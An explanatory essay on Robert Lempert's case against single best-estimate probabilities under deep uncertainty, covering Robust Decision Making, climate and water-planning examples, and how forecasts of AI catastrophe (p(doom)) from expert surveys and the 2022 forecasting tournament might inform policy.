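# Robert Lempert's case against forced best-estimate probabilities, and what it means for estimates of AI catastrophe

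## When Lempert says not to give a single probability

Robert Lempert argues that when experts cannot agree on a probability, an analyst should look for policies that do acceptably well whichever expert turns out to be right, rather than reduce their disagreement to one best estimate. Lempert is a policy analyst at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, and studies decisions that people must take before anyone can say how likely the outcomes are. He has a doctorate in applied physics and works mainly on climate change and water supply. His RAND staff profile, *Robert J. Lempert*, also lists him as a coordinating lead author for the sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

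Lempert's advice bears on "p(doom)", the personal probability that people who work on AI risk often give for AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He seems never to have written about p(doom) itself. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that deliberately excluded existential risk and had twelve participants work backwards from two hopeful futures set in 2045. Anyone who applies his argument to AI catastrophe is therefore extending it from climate policy, where he mainly developed it.

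### Predict, then act

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town could build a flood wall for $10 million, and the wall would prevent all of the $100 million of damage that a severe flood would otherwise do during its lifetime. If the chance of such a flood is 5%, the expected loss without the wall is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, so the town does better not to build. At 20%, the expected loss is $20 million, and the town does better to build. The break-even probability is 10%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the wall.

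Lempert calls the usual procedure "predict, then act". Experts settle the probabilities, the analyst works out the expected result of each policy, and the policy with the best expected result is chosen. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, write that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold. They also see the procedure as partly a historical accident, because analysts developed many of its tools in the 1950s, when computing was scarce and reducing the future to a few best estimates saved work. In Scientia's profile *Dr Robert Lempert* (2018), Lempert recalls the arguments at RAND when he arrived in the mid-1980s. Sceptics had challenged the builders of military models to forecast the Falklands war while the British fleet was still at sea, and the builders had declined, saying their models were only for "insight".

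Now suppose half of the town's hydrologists put the chance of flood at 5% and half at 20%. The average, 12.5%, is above the break-even point, so the town builds. If the council sees only the average, it won't know that half of its experts think the wall is a waste of money.

For this kind of situation Lempert and colleagues borrowed the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and supplied their own definition. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, if the analysts cannot tell, or the people making the decision dispute, at least one of these things:

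- the right models of how the system works;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Asteroid impacts mostly fail this test. Astronomers share one theory of orbits and can count the objects that come near the Earth, and few people dispute that a large impact would be bad. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, could therefore use impact risk to illustrate a standard calculation of what better information is worth. The remedy is also fairly clear. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) treats an impact as a disaster that people can prevent with vigilance and enough warning. The contrast is weaker for human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, finds deep uncertainty in every estimate of extinction risk, including the risk from asteroids, because such events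 are either very rare or without precedent.

Climate change over a century meets the test on all three counts. Researchers use rival models of the economy, nobody has a track record from which to infer the odds of a technological breakthrough, and rich and poor countries value the damage differently. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) groups runaway AI with climate tipping points as unprecedented events whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify. Lempert co-authored a RAND (2024) assessment that covers both asteroids and AI.

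### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions for the 21st century, built with six computer models, and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely global warming is before trying to combat it. He reasoned that a risk consists of what can happen and how likely it is, so officials who hear only what can happen cannot judge how much to spend on protection.

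Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic answered him the same year, defending the scenarios. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues summarise their argument in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, a 2024 history. Probabilities would mislead, the argument goes, because the uncertainties are intrinsic and because social and technological systems are reflexive, meaning that people react to forecasts. For example, a confident prediction of high emissions might prompt policies that reduce them.

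Three years later, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) joined the debate with *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They were replying to a push inside the IPCC for probability distributions that would represent the consensus of scientists, and did not single out Schneider. They proposed reversing the analysis by starting with the available policies, finding the conditions under which each one does badly, and only then asking how likely those conditions are. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method of Lempert's group, does this by running computer models over hundreds or thousands of possible futures.

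Neither camp won outright. An IPCC guidance paper that Schneider co-wrote in 2000 tied verbal levels of confidence to ranges of probability, so that "medium confidence" meant 33% to 67%. Later guidance kept a scale for probabilities and added a separate, non-probabilistic one for confidence. According to Lempert and colleagues, by the sixth assessment IPCC authors were giving probabilities for the causes of sea-level rise they understood with at least medium confidence, and using storylines to describe the less understood behaviour of ice sheets. Lempert has an interest in telling the history this way, but the sea-level example does look like his position put into practice.

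### His reasons

One complaint is that a single figure hides what people disagree about. For example, in 2007 the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee to insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) report in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that RAND analysts varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. The agencies' budget estimates therefore hid a contested guess about what Congress would do. This is RAND's account of its own work, but the point about the assumption doesn't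 depend on who makes it.

Lempert also thinks that best estimates breed overconfidence. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2003 that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so questioning them more carefully does not prevent this. Analysts whose job is to supply forecasts also have an incentive to be overconfident, because narrower forecasts make them look better. The 2004 essay uses the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "the fallacy of misplaced concreteness" to describe treating a number that summarises an abstract idea as if it were a fact about the world. As evidence of overconfidence, Lempert and colleagues cite an estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, that was much wider than the IPCC's range. But that estimate is itself a probability distribution, so this reason alone supports wider distributions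 and does not show that analysts should do without them.

Asking for a single probability also invites a fight over the forecast. Politicians and lobbyists know which assumptions favour which policies, and Lempert and colleagues expect each side to choose the probabilities that suit its ideology or finances. The parties then argue about projections instead of what to do. In a talk, Lempert (2015) contrasted "agree on assumptions" with "agree on decisions" and recommended the second for deeply uncertain problems. People with quite different views of the climate can vote for the same I-beams and levees. Opponents can still fight over which futures to test, just as they fight over probabilities, and the 2004 essay concedes that the choice of models, ranges and candidate policies is subjective. But a dissenter can add a future to the test without first having to discredit everyone else's forecast.

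The reason that seems to me to carry most weight concerns the policies that nobody gets round to considering.

If the town argues only about whether the chance of flood is 5% or 20%, people might not mention banning building in the low-lying streets, or building a cheaper wall with foundations strong enough to raise it later. Either option could be worthwhile at both probabilities. A plan tuned to one forecast can also fail badly when the forecast is wrong, and Lempert and colleagues add that trying to estimate probabilities may divert research money from finding more robust options. But where people have few ways to hedge, predict-then-act is probably more useful, according to the 2004 essay.

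Lempert's recent wording is broader. Lempert (2025) writes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that prediction-based methods "can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions" at a time when some transformation of society is inevitable. The "Great Acceleration" is the 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and in its effects on the planet. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, an essay for the magazine Zócalo, Lempert (2025) wants experts to stop asking what will happen and to help find policies that "generate good outcomes no matter what the future brings". This goes further than his method, since the 2003 definition of a robust policy requires only that it perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

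### Where he still uses probabilities

Lempert still sees a use for probabilities. The terrorism study began with a commercial firm's estimates of the likelihood of attack and then varied them. Lempert and colleagues accept that scientists might reach a consensus on a physical quantity such as climate sensitivity that would convince any reasonable party. They doubt that such a consensus is possible on the chance that new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper.

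The 2004 essay separates two uses of probability. A scientist may use it to state a fact about the world, such as that climate sensitivity is more likely to be 2.5°C than 4.5°C. An analyst may use it to summarise a comparison, such as that policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts more weight above 3.5°C than below it. People can accept the comparison while disagreeing about the distribution. For the same reason, Lempert is willing to run an analysis with several rival sets of probabilities to see whether the recommendation changes.

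### Does every choice imply a probability?

The strongest objection to Lempert goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in the 1920s to measure a person's degree of belief by the bets that person would take. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a proof that anyone whose preferences among all possible acts obey certain rules of consistency chooses as if maximising expected value (strictly, expected utility), with one definite probability for each event. On this view, if the town council builds the wall to save money, it is acting as though the chance of flood were above 10%, and declining to state its estimate only shields that estimate from criticism. Schneider's side made a similar case about policymakers, arguing, as Lempert and colleagues fairly report, that if experts give no probabilities, officials will make up their own with politics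 in mind.

The council's vote for the wall shows that it is acting on a probability above 10%, but not whether that probability is 11% or 60%. Savage gets a single number only by assuming that people can rank every conceivable bet consistently.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why that supposition is doubtful. He described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When the prize is the same, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black, *b*, fits both choices. The chance of red is 1/3, so preferring red to black means that *b* is below 1/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3 and the chance of "red or yellow" is 1 − *b*, so preferring "black or yellow" means that *b* is above 1/3.

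The contradiction disappears if the probability is imprecise, meaning a range instead of a single number. Suppose *b* can be anything from 0 to 2/3 and people judge each bet by its worst case. Then red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. This ranking matches what people choose.

A follower of Savage can say that these people are making a mistake, and the experiment alone cannot settle whether they are. Ranges also have a drawback, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated in 2010 with a pair of bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not; the other has the payoffs reversed. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But a person whose probability for the event runs from 10% to 90%, and who judges each bet by its worst case, may turn down both, one after the other. Defenders of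 ranges reply that such a person should plan the two choices together. That is sensible, but it adds a rule that Savage's theory does not need. Savage himself was less strict than the objection suggests. Lempert and colleagues note that he offered groups who are "vague" about their probabilities a rule of thumb, which is to keep the largest possible regret small. Regret here means how much worse a policy does than the best one available for the future that occurs.

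So the reply defeats the claim that a precise number must lie behind every decision, but the council still has to decide. With a range of 5% to 20% and a break-even point of 10%, expected value doesn't settle the council's choice, and any rule it uses will favour one end of the range. Lempert's better defence against the charge of hiding something is that his method makes the threshold explicit. The 2004 essay charts how probable drastic climate damage and high climate variability would have to be before a policymaker should abandon the robust policy for another.

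Schneider's practical worry is more convincing than the theorem. Lempert and colleagues answer that officials already believe whichever expert probabilities match their politics. They may well be right, but they do not show that officials behave better without those probabilities. An expert who can narrow a range from 1–50% to 5–20% should say so, and Lempert's position allows this. A council that votes for the wall on the narrower range should still tell its critics the 10% threshold and explain why it would rather risk wasting $10 million than face a $100 million flood unprotected.

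## How to compare policies without agreeing on a probability

The town's 10% threshold was easy to find because the council had only two options and one uncertain number. Most plans involve more options and more uncertain numbers. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the agency revisit the plan in 2007 with RDM, without first settling on a climate forecast.

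### The five steps

The people with a stake in the decision first frame it by listing their goals, the policies open to them and the things they cannot predict. Analysts supply a model, usually a computer simulation, that connects the three. Framing also includes deciding what counts as failure. For the water agency, a plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate made when the agency drew it up. A bad framing tends to become apparent when a participant can't find their own concern in the results. If the agency had counted only the cost of pipes and pumps, for example, a plan that left customers short of water would have looked cheap.

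The analysts then choose which quantities to vary and how far, and run each policy through many futures. RAND varied six quantities across 200 cases, and the 2005 plan failed in nearly 120 of them. This does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had shown that the 200 cases were equally likely. If every policy passes in every future, the ranges are probably too narrow. Ranges can also be too wide. In a 2000 study of carbon taxes and clean-technology subsidies, Robalino and Lempert kept only the futures in which their model reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years, which left 1,611. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) uses this study as its main illustration of RDM.

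In the third step, scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a short description of what the failures have in common. The water plan had high costs when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Without that combination, the plan should do reasonably well. Analysts choose how simple to make the description, and they can check that it covers most of the failures and that most of the cases that fit it are failures. A simpler description, such as "dry years", is easy to remember but would probably include many futures in which the plan works.

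Probabilities come in at the fourth step, when people weigh the trade-offs. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to choose option B over option A. Robalino and Lempert answered this kind of question with a chart that had the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability that clean technology would spread more slowly than standard economics assumes on the other. A tax combined with a subsidy beat a tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or high, so an official who thinks both are low should prefer the tax alone. The parties also have to choose a measure of performance, such as cost or regret. If switching measures changes the ranking, they need to discuss which measure they care about before trusting either ranking.

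Finally, they revise the policies and test them again. The water agency considered keeping its early investments but checking the gap between projected supply and demand every five years, and taking further action if the gap passed a preset limit. This adaptive version failed in about 30 cases instead of nearly 120. The agency chose to recycle more water and store more surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. Further measures could have removed almost all of the remaining failures, but they were harder to carry out.

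Analysts can spot a badly chosen warning sign because action comes too late in the new runs. They can also search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. Robalino and Lempert ran a search algorithm for most of the time they spent writing their paper, and it found no such futures.

According to Lempert and colleagues, the exercise helped the agency build consensus, even among ratepayers who were skeptical of climate change. This is RAND's account of its own project, and it includes no comparison with a similar agency that planned in the usual way.

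### An invented example with three AI policies

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies on advanced AI and considers two possible futures, one benign and one dangerous. The numbers below are invented, and the units of loss are arbitrary.

| Policy | Loss if benign | Loss if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged development with a trigger to stop | 5 | 30 | 10 |

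Proceeding is best in the benign future, and strict limits are best in the dangerous one. The largest regret from proceeding therefore comes in the dangerous future, where it is 100 − 20, or 80. The staged policy is best in neither future, but its regrets are only 5 and 10.

Let *p* be the probability of the dangerous future. The expected loss is 100*p* from proceeding, 20 from strict limits and 5 + 25*p* from the staged policy. Proceeding and the staged policy have equal expected losses when 100*p* = 5 + 25*p*, or *p* = 1/15 (about 6.7%). The staged policy and strict limits have equal expected losses when 5 + 25*p* = 20, or *p* = 60%. Between those two probabilities, the staged policy has the lowest expected loss.

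Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% can support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

A third person, who puts the probability at 2%, expects to lose 2 by proceeding and 5.5 under the staged policy, and so prefers to proceed. Here the disagreement about probability does change which policy people prefer. Averaging the three estimates, to about 21%, would favour the staged policy and hide the disagreement, as averaging did in the town. The three would do better to discuss whether the probability is above or below 6.7%, which is a narrower question than what *p* is.

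The agreement between the first two people also depends on the 30 in the table, which is based on the trigger mostly working. If they come to think that a government would hesitate to act on it, and raise the loss from 30 to 60, the staged policy is best only between about 11% and 27%. The person at 10% then narrowly prefers to proceed, and the person at 50% prefers strict limits. If the loss reaches 80, the staged policy doesn't beat both of the others at any probability. So the two can skip the argument about *p* only if they roughly agree on how well the trigger would work.

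### The lake

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simulation to compare robust policies with the policy that maximizes expected value. In the simulation, a village beside a clear lake wants economic development, which will add phosphorus to the water. Above some phosphorus level, the lake will suddenly turn cloudy, perhaps permanently, and the villagers disagree about what that level is.

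The study compared the policy with the highest expected utility to policies chosen by three versions of robustness and by the precautionary principle, which roughly means avoiding serious harm even when the evidence for it is incomplete. The first version of robustness gives up some expected performance to depend less on assumptions, the second looks for acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three led to similar policies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust policy may be preferable to the one with the highest expected utility when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives.

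*Lab 4* (2025), from the university course ENGS 199.20, re-runs a simplified version of the analysis. The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results, so the figures are only illustrative. The village's best estimate of the threshold is about 0.8 on the model's scale, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. One policy is tuned to the best estimate and the other is much more cautious. If the threshold is 0.9, the tuned policy scores 15.2 over a century and the cautious one scores 7.3, a difference of about 8. If the threshold is 0.3, the tuned policy scores −310.8 and the cautious one scores −17.4, a difference of about 293.

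If those were the only two possibilities, the village should choose the tuned policy only if it is more than about 97% confident that the threshold is the high one, which is odds of about 37 to 1 (293 divided by 8). If the village had good reason to be that confident, the cautious policy would waste money.

The tuned policy fails even though it is adaptive. The villagers keep measuring, and they cut pollution when they learn the threshold is lower than they thought. But in this model the measurements are least accurate when the lake is far from its threshold, and under the tuned policy the villagers make big cuts only after the lake has tipped. The staged AI policy has the same weakness if the first clear sign of danger is the damage itself.

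A later study of the same kind of lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, also found that the expected-utility policy performed much worse under deep uncertainty. But both studies use a problem with a threshold past which outcomes suddenly get much worse, which is where one would expect caution to help. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, describe robustness as accepting a small loss in expected performance for a large gain in the worst cases. When the worst cases are only slightly worse than the rest, a robust policy offers little gain, and the policy with the best expected performance is probably the better choice.

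### Who picks the futures and the policies?

An analyst can change which policy the test selects by changing what goes into it. Suppose we add a fourth AI policy, an emergency moratorium, with a loss of 40 in the benign future and 0 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret is 40, so nobody who wants to keep regret low would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the dangerous future from 20 to 0, which raises the staged policy's largest regret from 10 to 30. The largest regret for strict limits stays at 20, which is now the lowest of the four.

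This result is odd because there is no probability at which strict limits now have the lowest expected loss. The staged policy has a lower expected loss than strict limits when the probability is below 60%, and the moratorium does when it is above 50%.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the effect to a spoiler candidate in an election, who cannot win but changes who does. They would replace regret with a fixed threshold. For example, if the government refuses any policy that could lose more than 35, the staged policy and strict limits both pass, whether or not anyone has thought of a moratorium. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

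Lempert and his co-authors defended regret in 2003 by arguing that decision-makers want policies that will not look foolish in retrospect. That describes officials fairly, but it is a weak reason to use regret when lives are at stake. RDM doesn't depend on regret, though. The water agency's own test was a cost limit, which stayed the same whatever other plans were being considered.

The choice of futures is harder to defend. Suppose the analysts write nine versions of the benign AI future and one of the dangerous future, and count how often each of the original three policies keeps its regret below 4. Proceeding passes in nine of the ten futures. If they instead write nine dangerous versions and one benign, strict limits pass in nine of the ten. Each count implicitly gives one kind of future a 90% probability, which nobody has defended. Mogensen and Thorstad argue more generally that counting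 futures treats them as equally likely, and that since exactly one of the futures will happen, it is difficult to deny that these weights are probabilities.

Lempert's best reply is that the count is meant to find weaknesses, and that people can apply their own probabilities at the fourth step. This works as long as nobody judges a plan by the count alone. The water study comes close to doing that when it compares plans by how many of the 200 cases they fail. A drop from nearly 120 failures to 25 means the plan succeeds under many more combinations of bad luck, but how much that helps ratepayers depends on how likely those combinations are.

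The search for counter-examples may also turn up futures that neither side had thought of, but the algorithm can only search inside the model, so it will not find a danger that the modellers left out. More fundamentally, people may disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, use the lake again to show how an analysis could include several framings. The list of policies needs scrutiny too, because two competent teams could bring a council different shortlists. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On Considering Robustness in the Search Phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three ways of generating candidate policies for the lake and found that the method affects how robust the candidates are.

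### A rule of choice or a practical shortcut?

"Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough. Robust satisficing means choosing the policy that is good enough across the widest range of futures or plausible probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is meant to compete with expected value as an account of what makes a decision right, or to serve as a practical way of reaching good decisions.

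If robustness is an account of what makes a decision right, it has to explain what it means to do well across the "widest" range of plausible probabilities. Saying that a policy does well on most of them requires weighting them, and averaging them with those weights gives a single probability. Someone who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 50% chance of danger, for example, is committed to 30%. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that if the evidence is too vague to make any one probability correct, the weights do not measure the chance that each is correct, so there is no reason to average them. They are unsure how convincing this is, partly because Lempert and his colleagues often write that the likelihoods are unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist.

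Mogensen and Thorstad also explain why one might ask for a "good enough" policy instead of the "best" one, by treating each plausible probability as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters favour a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone. If an analyst splits the first policy into versions with a large and a small subsidy, each might get 30%, and the tax alone would win. If voters can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, most of the 60% will approve both versions and the split does no harm. This is a good argument against counting only first choices, but they acknowledge that it does not show that approval voting is better than every other system.

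Thorstad has since sided with the practical reading. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* he argues that RDM and similar methods are shortcuts suited to large organisations. One of his examples is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century without reliable local climate forecasts. Planners risked leaving historic districts exposed if they built the walls too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built them too high. Thorstad argues that they should not simply maximise expected value, because calculating the best decision may not be the best way to reach a good one. For example, a parent who worked out the expected value of every kindness would probably make the family worse off, even by the standard of expected value.

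As a shortcut, robust decision making (RDM) needs evidence that it works, but there isn't much. The policies play out over decades, and existing evaluations mostly study how people use the tools and what they think of them. In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006), Lempert, Groves and colleagues accepted that the claim of better decisions would have to be tested. They also wrote that RDM does not determine the best policy but only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Mogensen and Thorstad thank Lempert for a related objection, that their focus on robust satisficing may be too narrow because RDM analysts sometimes compare the results of several rules.

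The practical reading is easier to defend, and it covers most of the AI example. People whose estimates fall between 6.7% and 60% can all choose the staged policy on ordinary expected value, and the analysis only spares them from arguing over the exact probability. But someone whose own range runs from 2% to 10% is in the same position as the town council. The break-even point of 6.7% falls inside that range, so they need a further rule. Minimizing the largest regret would favour the staged policy, at least if a moratorium isn't among the options.

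## What to do with an estimate of AI catastrophe

In the invented staged-development example, the break-even point between proceeding and staged development was a 6.7% chance of AI catastrophe, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. But two people who both say "10%" may be forecasting different events, so a policymaker should ask five things about a p(doom) before comparing it with any threshold:

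- which outcome it describes;
- by what date;
- what it assumes governments and companies will do;
- how the forecaster arrived at it;
- how far other informed people disagree.

### What the figures describe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June, defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about outcomes similar to extinction, and it worded the question in four ways, according to its *FAQ*. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked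 them about "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction.

| Forecasters | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% |
| FRI's expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Something like human extinction | 100 years or no date, depending on wording | 5% (10% on one wording) |
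| FRI's "concerned" participants | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| FRI's "skeptical" participants | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |

The 2% and the 10% come from the same experts in the same weeks. They differ because FRI asked the experts to imagine two worlds, one in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The date matters as much, since the same experts' medians are only 0.08% and 1% by 2030. The median is 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

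The concerned and skeptical groups also look closer over a longer period. They gave median estimates of 40% and 30%, respectively, for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population and very low reported well-being.

FRI's panel made its forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress but not on policy. Some panellists thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures first. Their low estimates would no longer apply if an official used them as a reason not to prepare those measures.

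### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree is FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

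Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until 2100, but researchers can pay forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this reciprocal scoring. Skilled forecasters on one team guess the median answer of another skilled team, and find out within days how close they were. If everyone expects the other team to study the question carefully, a forecaster's best guess is the answer they would reach by studying it carefully themselves. This works less well where there is little evidence to find, because a forecaster may then do best by copying the last published median.

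The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results for AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

Four months of discussion barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Tournament participants have offered more mundane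 explanations in the comments on FRI's announcement. The notes were hasty, replies could take a week, and about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

How a survey asks for a number can matter even more than whom it asks. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could lower an estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

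By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

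Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who insists on using the estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because training in forecasting usually helps more than knowledge of the subject. The results remove much of the reason for that preference, but they don't show that the specialists are right about extinction. FRI found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk, and none of the 38 questions tests whether a very capable AI would kill people.

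### What RAND did instead

RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written to meet a requirement of US law, covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. Lempert worked on its crosscutting themes, and his colleagues Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop wrote on AI. The report gives two reasons under the heading "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

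One problem is that there is too little evidence to estimate the probability of some catastrophes with confidence. AI is an entirely new kind of risk, supervolcanoes rarely erupt, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Analysts often fill such gaps by questioning experts in a structured way, but RAND's team thought this would probably fall short for very new risks. They would have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future. By low confidence they mean that the present understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

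The other reason is that people often rank risks by multiplying probability by consequence, and the evidence for RAND's six risks ranges from the orbits of asteroids to opinions about future software. A ranking by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". This is a good reason not to put asteroids and AI on one scale, but it applies less to an official who is only deciding what to do about AI.

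Kalra and Lathrop call the risk from AI "deeply uncertain" and quote the definition that Lempert and colleagues gave in 2003. They expect AI to do harm mainly by making other catastrophes more likely or worse, and nobody has a credible probability distribution for global nuclear war even without AI. They report four sets of estimates. In surveys of AI researchers, the median probability that advanced AI would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. In another study, 80 participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Kalra and Lathrop treat these figures as evidence of what people in the field think, and do not base any of their own analysis on them.

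The report replaces probabilities with what climate researchers call storylines. A storyline traces a disaster from cause to consequence and identifies what could stop it at each step. For example, an electricity company might use AI to forecast demand. An attacker sends customers fake discount offers that shift their consumption into the busiest hours, causing a blackout that reaches hospitals. An official who reads this can see several ways to intervene, such as testing the system against false data, keeping a person in charge of the grid, or keeping the old software available as a backup. Analysts can also mark which steps they understand and which are guesses.

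The official does not learn how much to spend on the grid and how much on preventing an AI takeover. Judgements of likelihood also return, but in words. The AI chapter describes AI as about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". One reader may take that to mean 5% and another 50%.

RAND's report also treats recovery from an AI catastrophe as inapplicable, because one could happen in so many undefined ways. That seems the wrong lesson to draw from deep uncertainty, since not knowing which disaster is coming is normally a reason to make preparations that would help after many kinds. For solar storms, the same report lists preparations like this, such as food stocks and well-funded emergency services.

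### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than RAND. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they want governments to ignore the forecasts. They argue that a legitimate government owes people a justification they can examine when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They see only three ways to justify a probability.

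A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but we can learn little from either about losing control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but there is no such theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

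The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, pointing out that people do know some relevant things. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low estimate, and AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason to raise it. This is a fair answer to the claim that the numbers have no basis, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 10%, and the policy in the staged-development example depends on that choice.

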